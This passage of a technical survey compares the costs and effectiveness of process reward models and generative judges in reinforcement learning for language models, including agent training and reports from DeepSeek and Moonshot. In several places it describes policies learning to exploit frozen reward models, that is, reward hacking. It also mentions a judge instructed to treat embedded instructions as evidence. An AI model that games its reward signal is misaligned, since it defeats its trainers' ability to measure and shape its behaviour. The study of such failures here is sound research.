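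## Measured costs in labels, computation and time

Most of the work for a PRM usually comes before policy training starts, because its developers need a label for every reasoning step. A prompted judge takes almost no work to set up, but it has to generate text about the policy's rollouts at every update. Which one uses fewer resources over a whole run depends on the number of updates and how often the PRM needs retraining.

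### Building a scorer

Rahman and colleagues point out that the 800,000 human labels in PRM800K cover only 12,000 problems. That is about 67 labels per problem. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per label, the full set would cost $80,000. A PRM for another subject would need a new set of labels.

Monte Carlo labelling uses computation instead of human annotators. For a solution with ten steps of 100 tokens each, a completer might write eight completions from the end of every step but the last. If the completions are as long as the text they replace, they total 36,000 tokens, 36 times the length of the solution. The survey by Liu and colleagues collects some measurements of computation and time. Generating the data for one PRM, HRM, took 2,457 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour each), while training it took about 120. The Athena-PRM team labelled their data in 10 hours on eight GPUs,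 but estimated that ordinary Monte Carlo labels would have taken 20 days.

Sullivan (2025) proved in *GRPO Is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, in common settings, ordinary GRPO already contains a rough Monte Carlo process reward. If three rollouts begin with the same words and one of them is right, the update treats those words as if their reward were one third. This requires no extra labels or rollouts, because GRPO already samples the rollouts it uses. In an experiment with groups of six rollouts, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained some shared opening. However, a shared opening may be only a few words long, and the signal ends where the rollouts diverge. GRPO baselines with these settings already include this signal, so any gain from a PRM over such a baseline is in addition to it.

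Labels written by a language model need less text per solution than Monte Carlo labels, but the total can still be large. Rahman and colleagues collected their 16 checks per solution for 8 solutions to each of 8,000 problems. That makes 1,024,000 written checks for about 63,000 training examples. The repetition did improve the labels. In a small comparison with human labels, the majority of 16 checks agreed with people on 89% of steps, and a single check on 76%. The table gives the F1 on ProcessBench of the judges trained on these labels:

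| Texts written per solution | Judge that only marks steps | Judge that explains its marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single check) | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| 3 (a check, a critique of it, a revised check) | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 (a majority vote on each step) | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Three texts gave about half of the improvement for the first kind of judge and somewhat less for the second. The judge that only marks steps reached 65.1 with 16 checks by a 14-billion-parameter model, more than with a single check by the usual 32-billion-parameter model.

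Labelling only the solutions that the PRM is uncertain about also reduces the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a PRM 32 small output layers that each score every step. A reasoning model labelled a solution for training only if, for some step, the layers disagreed or their average score was not close to 0 or 1. On a set of 100,000 solutions, this method used half the labels and matched the F1 of training on the full set.

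They then applied the method to about 1.06 million solutions and labelled 563,000. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They estimate that labelling the Qwen model's data took more than 17 billion generated tokens, and that labelling their own took 6% of that. Selection removed just 47% of the labels, so it explains only part of the difference in tokens. Most of the rest probably comes from the Qwen team's use of Monte Carlo completions as well as model-written labels. The estimate is rough because the Qwen data isn't public.

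A judge trained for the task can take a lot of computation to build as well as to run. According to Liu and colleagues, producing the Monte Carlo data for *StepWiser* took 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours. *REAL* (2026) lists 800 GPU-hours for training Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge.

### The cost of one update

Suppose an update uses 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, and every rollout has ten steps of 100 tokens. The policy generates 2,048 solutions, or about 2 million tokens. A PRM reads these tokens once and returns a score for every step. A judge reads the same text and, if it generates one 800-token check per solution, adds about 1.6 million tokens.

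Now suppose a judge assesses each step in a separate call and generates 300 tokens each time, for a total of 6.1 million tokens per update. It also rereads the earlier steps at every call, so it reads 100 tokens for step 1, 200 for step 2, and so on up to 1,000. That makes 5,500 input tokens per solution and 11.3 million per update.

The price list of a company that sells model training by the token, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, allows a rough conversion into money. For Qwen3-8B, a million tokens cost $0.195 to read, $0.039 to read again from a cache, $0.60 to write and $0.44 to train on. If the policy and the scorer both cost this much to run, one update comes to:

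| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, writing and learning | – | 2.0 million | $2.13 |
| PRM | 2.0 million | 0 | $0.40 |
| Judge, one check per solution | 2.0 million | 1.6 million | $1.38 |
| Judge, one check per step | 11.3 million | 6.1 million | $5.88 |
| The same, with a cache | 2.0 million new, 9.2 million cached | 6.1 million | $4.45 |

These figures leave out the problem texts and the judge's instructions. The PRM adds 19% to the computation for the update, and the judge that grades whole solutions adds 65%. The judge that grades steps separately uses twice as much computation as the policy, even with a cache that stores the model's internal results for text it has already read. Caching can't reduce the computation for writing text, which makes up 83% of that judge's total.

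A stronger judge can cost far more than the policy. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, one 800-token check per solution would cost $102 per update, or about $51,000 over 500 updates, compared with about $1,100 for the policy.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

A model can process a finished text in parallel because it has all the tokens from the start. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so 800 tokens take 800 passes through the model, one after another. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, identify this sequential writing as the main use of time in reinforcement learning for language models. A scorer that returns only a number can usually avoid sequential writing.

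Batching reduces the GPU time per check because the GPU loads the model's parameters from memory once per pass and can use them for hundreds of checks at once. Each check still takes all 800 passes to finish.

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, published ratios between generative and number-only scorers range from about 5 to about 1,100. The smallest comes from a test in which scoring 1,000 samples took 92.5 seconds with a generative scorer and 18.7 seconds with a number-only one. The largest compares only the number of tokens each scorer writes. It overstates the difference in cost because it leaves out the tokens that both scorers have to read. In the example above, the judge writes 800 tokens per solution and the PRM writes none, but the judge costs only 3.5 times as much.

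### What published runs spent

Checking answers takes almost no time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards for the first stage of reinforcement learning took a total of 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, over 150 updates. In the longer second stage, a typical update of the 8-billion-parameter policy took 462 seconds, and generating responses took 373 of those seconds.

A generative judge adds text generation to a training process that already spends most of its time generating text. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions through several rounds of search. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, assessed whether each round found new evidence and whether its reasoning was sound. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs with the judge and 8.8 hours on four without it, a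 66% increase in GPU time. The judge raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy from 29.9% to 31.4%. In the *RRC* experiments, using a judge took 28% more time than using a scalar model.

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge assessed each criterion in a separate call, and these calls took more time than any other part of the run. Each run lasted about 26 hours, even though the judge ran on a fast external service. Using that service also left the memory of the team's one GPU free for the policy. PRMs need memory too. An 8-billion-parameter scorer needs about 16 gigabytes for its parameters at the usual 16-bit precision, whether or not it generates text. A generative judge needs additional memory for the text it is generating.

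Published compute totals often leave out the scorer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports about 11,300 GPU-hours for its experiments, but this covers only policy training. The judges ran on other machines or through paid services.

### What the 38 dollars in Step-GRPO cover

The lowest price for training with a PRM comes from *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 36.7% on AIME 2024 after training that cost $38. The rival methods it compares against cost over $1,000.

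The $38 pays for one 24-hour run on four RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. That is 96 GPU-hours at about 40 cents each, based on another project's price schedule. The run used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The $38 excludes the cost of building the PRM, an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model by Skywork. The paper also gives no separate cost for preparing the data, which involved testing a weaker model on about 31,000 problems and filtering the rest with GPT-4o. The policy started from a model that already scored 28.7% on AIME 2024.

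The figure shows that a small, ready-made PRM is cheap to run, but the saving over the $1,000 methods may not come from the PRM. The small policy, LoRA and cheap hardware would have lowered the price with any reward.

The method combines the PRM's step scores into one reward per solution, alongside an answer check and a format check. Li and colleagues clip each score $p_i$ to between 0 and 1 and add a bonus for early steps, $Q_i = p_i + 1/\sqrt{i+1}$, counting steps from zero. The reward for a solution with $n$ steps is

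$$r = \frac{1}{n\ln(n+e)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{Q_iQ_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q_iQ_k/T}},$$

with $T = 0.3$. The weights $w_{ij}$ favour steps that come early and already score well, so a bad step later on has little influence. With the invented scores of 0.97, 0.15 and 0.20 for the mask solution, the reward is 0.53. If all three steps scored 0.97, it would be 0.56. The PRM notices the nonsense about two days in a day, but the formula removes most of the penalty. The division by $\ln(n+e)$ also favours solutions with fewer steps. A single step that scores 0.97 earns 0.74.

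### Ways to make judging cheaper

A judge can start on finished rollouts while the policy is still writing the others. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger policy's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time, during which a judge could have scored the rest. For agents that operate a computer, *SeekJudge* (2026) found that judging during the trajectories instead of after them cut the overhead, most of it time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round. Asynchronous training also lets the policy write new rollouts before it has learned from the previous ones. Besta and colleagues explain that such systems limit how outdated those rollouts may become. Both methods save time but don't reduce the number of tokens the judge writes.

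In the example, cutting the check from 800 to 200 tokens lowers the judge's cost from $1.38 to $0.65 per update. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the training judge assessed three criteria per call and returned only verdicts. The prompt put the conversation before the criteria so that later calls about the same conversation could read it from the cache. Grouping criteria and cutting the written reasoning can both weaken the reward, as the earlier experiments on tied scores and short reasoning showed.

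A smaller judge can be enough for a simple task, as in the TP-GRPO experiments. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to price. GPT-OSS-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-8B but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, and Thinking Machines charges less for it. A training system that can wait for its scores can pay even less by using an asynchronous service. Doubleword, which sells access to open models, charges $0.10 per million output tokens from GPT-OSS-20B in its asynchronous service, compared with $0.45 at Thinking Machines. At Doubleword's price, the 1.6 million tokens in the example would cost $0.16, which is less than the PRM's input tokens cost at the Qwen3-8B price.

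Not every rollout has to be judged, which also saves money. PAPO uses its judge only to rank correct answers, so if 30% of the rollouts are correct, at most 30% of them need a judge call. Wang, Xi and colleagues use the judge's scores only for successful trajectories, so the failed ones don't need to be judged. When the answers are unknown, Liu and colleagues suggest a cascade, in which a cheap scorer handles most cases and passes the uncertain ones to a judge. In the example, scoring every solution with a PRM and sending a fifth of them to the judge would cost $0.68, about half the cost of judging them all.

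In a cascade, the judge never scores text that the PRM confidently overrates, and training will push the policy toward such text. A cascade could use Duan and colleagues' method for finding uncertain solutions to select which ones to send to the judge, but they used it to choose training data, not during reinforcement learning. In Choudhury's experiment, several PRMs still gave similar scores when the policy began to exploit them. A cascade should therefore also send the judge a random sample of the solutions that the PRM scores with high confidence.

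### When a retrained PRM costs more than a judge

Let $J$ and $P$ be the prices of judging and of PRM scoring for one update, and let $R$ be the price of retraining the PRM, including new labels. If the PRM needs retraining every $m$ updates, it costs more than a judge that needs none when

$$\frac{R}{m} > J - P.$$

In the example, $J - P$ is $0.98 for a judge of whole solutions and $4.05 for a judge of separate steps with a cache. Suppose each retraining uses 10,000 new solutions. One pass of training over them costs $4.40, and the rest of $R$ depends on the labels:

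| Source of labels | Price of labels | Updates before the PRM is cheaper than one check per solution | Updates before it is cheaper than one check per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 800-token check per solution | $6.75 | 11 | 3 |
| 16 checks per solution | $108 | 114 | 28 |
| Monte Carlo, eight completions per step | $216 | 224 | 54 |

Policies learned to exploit one frozen PRM in under 50 updates and PURE's in 270. A PRM that needs retraining every 50 updates uses fewer resources than a judge of whole solutions only if its labels come from single checks. If it needs retraining every 270 updates, it uses fewer resources than the judge with any of the three label sources.

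Building the first PRM also requires checks. The recipe of Rahman and colleagues uses a million, as many as a judge of whole solutions would make in 500 updates of the example. A team that plans a single short run would save money by using the judge directly, while a team that reuses the PRM for many runs would recover the cost of building it.

Retraining without new step labels, as PRIME does at every update, also costs money. If PRIME kept all the rollouts in the example, the PRM's reading would cost $0.40, the reference model's reading $0.40 and training $0.90. The total of $1.70 is more than the $1.38 for the judge, although PRIME's filter would remove some rollouts first.

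The cost comparison changes most when the judge is expensive. Having GPT-6 Astra write 10,000 checks to train a PRM would cost $500, while using it as the judge would cost $102 per update, so the PRM would be cheaper after five updates. However, the PRM would be less accurate than the judge, and the policy could still learn to exploit the PRM between retrainings.

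## Reports from agent training and from developers of large models

Most of the training runs so far used maths problems, where the policy writes the whole trajectory. When the policy is an agent that searches the web or calls other tools, part of the trajectory is text returned by those tools, which changes what a scorer has to judge.

### What changes when the policy uses tools

An agent's steps are easy to separate because each tool call ends a turn. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) treats the turn as the natural unit for training search agents. In their experiments, adjusting the update turn by turn worked better than adjusting it token by token, which agrees with the results for iStar.

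Trajectories are also longer. On 50 training questions, Wu and colleagues' agent averaged 17.7 turns. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports an average of 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web addresses per task. A judge that assesses every turn separately would need about 20 calls per trajectory.

A search can also go wrong in a way that is visible only in the result. In an example from *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026), an agent has to find which actor born on February 15, 1914 stars in *An Annapolis Story*. The agent correctly suspects Kevin McCarthy and searches for his date of birth. The search engine returns a politician of the same name, born in 1965, so the agent rejects the right answer. Adding the word "actor" to the query would have found the right man.

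The scorer therefore has to read the search results, which may contain text written to mislead it. *ProCAP* (2026) instructs its judge to treat any instructions embedded in the trajectory as evidence and not to follow them.

Some useful steps are hard to recognize before the end of a task. For example, one question asks for the dynasty of the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. An agent may learn that the monarch was Naratheinkha and that King Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. The fact about Narathu looks irrelevant until a later search shows that he was Naratheinkha's father.

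The judge in *SmartSearch* is given the correct answer and assesses whether a search was necessary and found what it should. The judge in *ProCAP* is given at most the five preceding turns and none of the later ones, and is instructed to assess each decision by the facts available beforehand. *SmartSearch* therefore rewards searches for being useful, while *ProCAP* can also give credit to a sensible search that finds nothing.

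*SmartSearch* adds a rule that gives a search no credit for novelty if too many of its documents were already retrieved. An irrelevant search would easily pass this rule, so the method still needs its judge.

### A critique and a score for the whole trajectory

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained a judge called Agent-RRM. It reads a complete trajectory without access to the correct answer and writes an analysis, a short critique of the flaws, and a score between 0 and 1. They started from Qwen3-8B, trained it to imitate assessments by GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained it with GRPO.

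The team tried three ways of using it with an agent that was also built on Qwen3-8B:

- **Critique only.** An untrained agent reads the critique of its first attempt and tries again.
- **Score only.** The agent trains with GRPO on the answer check plus 0.3 times the judge's score.
- **Both.** During training, the agent writes first attempts and then revisions based on the critiques. All of them go into one group, with the same reward formula. After training, the agent works without critiques.

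The table gives accuracy in percent on GAIA (varied tasks for an assistant), WebWalkerQA (finding information on websites), xbench (difficult searches) and Bamboogle (questions that combine several facts):

| Agent | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 53.6 |
| Untrained, second attempt after a critique | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained on the answer check only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 61.6 |
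| Trained on the answer check and the score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 72.8 |
| Trained with the score and the critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 76.8 |

The clearest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which differ only in the use of the judge's score. Adding the score improved results on all four benchmarks, by 1.8 to 11.2 points. The 2.9-point gain on GAIA amounts to three of 103 questions, and accuracy on GAIA's middle difficulty level fell from 36.5% to 30.8%.

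Adding the critiques improved results further, but if the number of first attempts stayed the same, it also doubled the number of trajectories in each group. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the critiques from the benefit of the extra attempts.

The weight of 0.3 ensures that a wrong answer never receives a higher reward than a right one. The weight has no effect in groups where every answer is wrong, because GRPO's normalization cancels it.

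The weight matters in mixed groups. On xbench and a set of competition maths problems, results were best with weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and slightly worse at 0.5. SCRIBE also worked best with a weight of 0.3.

### Principles for scoring each search

Agent-RRM gives one score per trajectory, whereas PPR, the method in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), scores every search. PPR gives a judge a list of principles, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. For each turn, the judge picks the principles that apply, writes an analysis and awards points. The turn's score $p_t$ is the points awarded divided by the maximum possible. The judge is a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on examples from about 2,000 search trajectories, filtered by GPT-5 and then by people.

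The team found that simply combining these scores with the answer check made training unstable. Their remedy, ReNorm, subtracts an assumed average of ½ from both the turn's score and the answer check $o$, which is 1 or 0:

$$r_t = \left(p_t - \tfrac12\right) + \left(o - \tfrac12\right) = p_t + o - 1.$$

If two searches score 0.9 and 0.4, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.4 when the final answer is right, and −0.1 and −0.6 when it is wrong. No search in a failed trajectory can get a positive reward, but better searches get smaller penalties.

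The formula leaves an incentive to pad successful trajectories, because each additional search can add up to 1 to the total, as much as the right answer does. The policies didn't exploit this incentive. The 3-billion-parameter policy, trained on questions that mostly need one fact, settled on a single valid search per question. Tasks that require many searches would be a harder test.

This policy averaged 49.1% accuracy on three question sets with ReNorm, 44.6% when the turn scores were summed and added to the final reward, and 38.4% when each turn received its raw score. Removing the principles from the judge lowered accuracy to 35.5%.

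Xu and colleagues also tried other scorers in the same training recipe. The table compares each scorer's accuracy on their own benchmark of search steps with the average accuracy of the resulting Qwen2.5 policies on seven question sets:

| Scorer of each search | Accuracy on search steps | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Search-R1, answer check only) | – | 32.7% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, returns a number | 55.9% | 29.2% | 34.0% |
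| Qwen3-8B, prompted judge | 59.0% | 32.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted judge | 11.6% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| PPR's trained judge, 8B | 61.3% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

(The paper prints 32.6% for the 7B policy trained with Skywork, but the seven scores average 34.0%.)

This comes closer than the earlier direct comparisons to testing a scorer that outputs only a number against generative judges as rewards for steps. But Skywork-Reward-V2 isn't a PRM, because it was trained on preferences between whole responses, without step labels. Its low result may only mean that it was poorly suited to scoring searches.

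The prompted judges also gave little or no benefit over the answer check, and they harmed the larger policy. One reason is that 10% to 30% of their replies weren't valid scores, while the trained judge's replies almost always were. The largest judge often answered the question itself instead of assessing the search, which explains its 11.6% on the benchmark. But the smaller policy trained with it did slightly better than the one trained with Qwen3-8B, so a test on fixed data again ranked the judges in the wrong order.

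Xu and colleagues present stability as a main advantage of PPR, since the other runs they plotted collapsed before step 300 or fluctuated severely. One of those runs was trained only on answer checks, so poor step scores can't fully explain the instability.

### Where the credit goes

Any comparison of scorers reflects both the quality of the scores and how training uses them. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, separated the two by scoring searches against known evidence instead of using a PRM or a judge. They built 14,000 questions from Wikipedia and recorded which passages answer each part, so a program could calculate how much of the required evidence each search had found.

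They compared three signals:

- **Coverage** is the share of the question's parts for which the agent has found the evidence.
- **Coverage with prerequisites** counts a part only when the agent has also found the evidence for the parts it depends on. In the Burma example, the agent has found two of three facts, so coverage is 2/3. With prerequisites it is 1/3, because the fact about Narathu doesn't count until the agent knows he was the father.
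- **Answer match** becomes 1 when a retrieved document contains the final answer.

Each signal entered training in one of two ways. As a trajectory bonus, it changed the reward for everything the policy wrote. As local credit, it changed the advantage only for the words of the search query that had found the evidence, relative to the same numbered search in other rollouts. All runs trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the same questions and for the same length of time. The score is the average word overlap with the reference answer on seven question sets:

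| Signal added to the outcome reward | How it entered training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.25 |
| Coverage | trajectory bonus | 52.64 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | trajectory bonus | 52.82 |
| Coverage | local credit | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | local credit | 52.96 |
| Answer match | local credit | 53.51 |
| Coverage | local credit, shuffled between rollouts | 52.22 |
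| Answer match | local credit, shuffled between rollouts | 50.39 |

Moving the coverage signal from the whole trajectory to the right search raised its benefit from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Most of the benefit disappeared when the same total credit was shuffled to the wrong searches. The stricter signal was slightly better as a trajectory bonus but clearly worse as local credit, so neither version of coverage is better in general. The two methods also differed in update size, which Huang and colleagues say a future comparison should match.

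VeriGate uses its PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. Here, limiting local coverage credit to groups with tied answer scores lowered performance by 2.3 points, while withholding it from those groups lowered performance by only 0.3. Although both limits also reduced the total credit, a reliable step signal seems to be useful well beyond the groups where the answer check gives no signal. A stricter limit makes sense for VeriGate, since a PRM makes mistakes that these annotations don't.

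The gain came from finding evidence more often. On 1,200 separate questions, the average share of the evidence found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. When the two policies had found the same share, they answered about equally well, so the reward for searching had not noticeably improved the use of that evidence.

Local credit can override the outcome, for example by reinforcing a good search in a failed trajectory. Wu and colleagues use the outcome to set the direction of every update and a step signal to set only its size. They compare the probability of a turn under the current policy with its probability under a copy of the policy that is given collected evidence for the answer. If the evidence doubles the probability of a turn in a failed trajectory, they halve the penalty for that turn. Successful trajectories get the ordinary GRPO update.

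After 100 training steps, this method matched or beat 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, with about 5% more computation per step. Training the policy to imitate the copy directly did worse than GRPO. With the evidence in its prompt, the copy took only 3.5 turns, compared with 17.7 without it, so a policy that imitates the copy stops searching before it has found anything.

### What developers report

Developers of large models describe their rewards in technical reports, but they usually don't include a matched run with a different reward. The reports therefore show which rewards worked well enough to keep, but not how much each one contributed.

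*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used no neural reward models for outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks, because policies tend to hack such models in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, reports that DeepSeek had tried PRMs early on and also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct.

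DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, received rewards for a correct result and the required format. Over 10,400 training steps with 512 rollouts each, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a large model can learn to reason well without step rewards. It is unknown whether a PRM would have helped or harmed the same run, but DeepSeek's concern is understandable given the run's length, since the frozen PRMs in PURE's and later experiments often failed within a few hundred training steps.

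DeepSeek used reward models that output only a score for general requests in the final version of R1. It introduced them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the second training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The safety model scored the reasoning too. Rewarding written reasoning may make it a less reliable guide to what the trained model is doing.

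DeepSeek had already used a generative judge for open-ended questions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gave feedback on its own answers, with voting to make the verdicts more reliable. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's score on RewardBench, a test of judging, from 87.0 to 89.6.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself acts as a generative judge, using rubrics to assess trajectories. Reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says that this makes the scoring robust and requires few human annotations, but its account of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge or a scalar reward model.

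R1 and V4 both use rules or tests where a program can check the result. For other tasks, V4 replaces R1's reward models, which output only a number, with judges. Its report doesn't describe separate rewards for reasoning steps, so V4 is evidence of a move to judges but not of a return to process rewards.

Moonshot AI has made similar choices. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor's summary of its reports, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses against a rubric, while for Kimi K3, an agentic judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They add that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek states in these reports whether its judges' scores are calibrated.

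Rubrics are also used for research agents. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is a weighted average of these scores.

When a policy judges its own outputs, the judge changes along with the text it assesses, which solves one problem of a frozen scorer. But the judge may share the policy's mistakes, and an update that improves the answers could make the verdicts worse. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured this with a software agent that compared pairs of its own successful solutions. Every ten training steps, the team compared 200 of the agent's verdicts with those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It declined somewhat late in training, while the agent's results kept improving. Both solutions in every pair had passed all the tests, so a bad verdict could favour a clumsy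 solution but not one that failed the tests.
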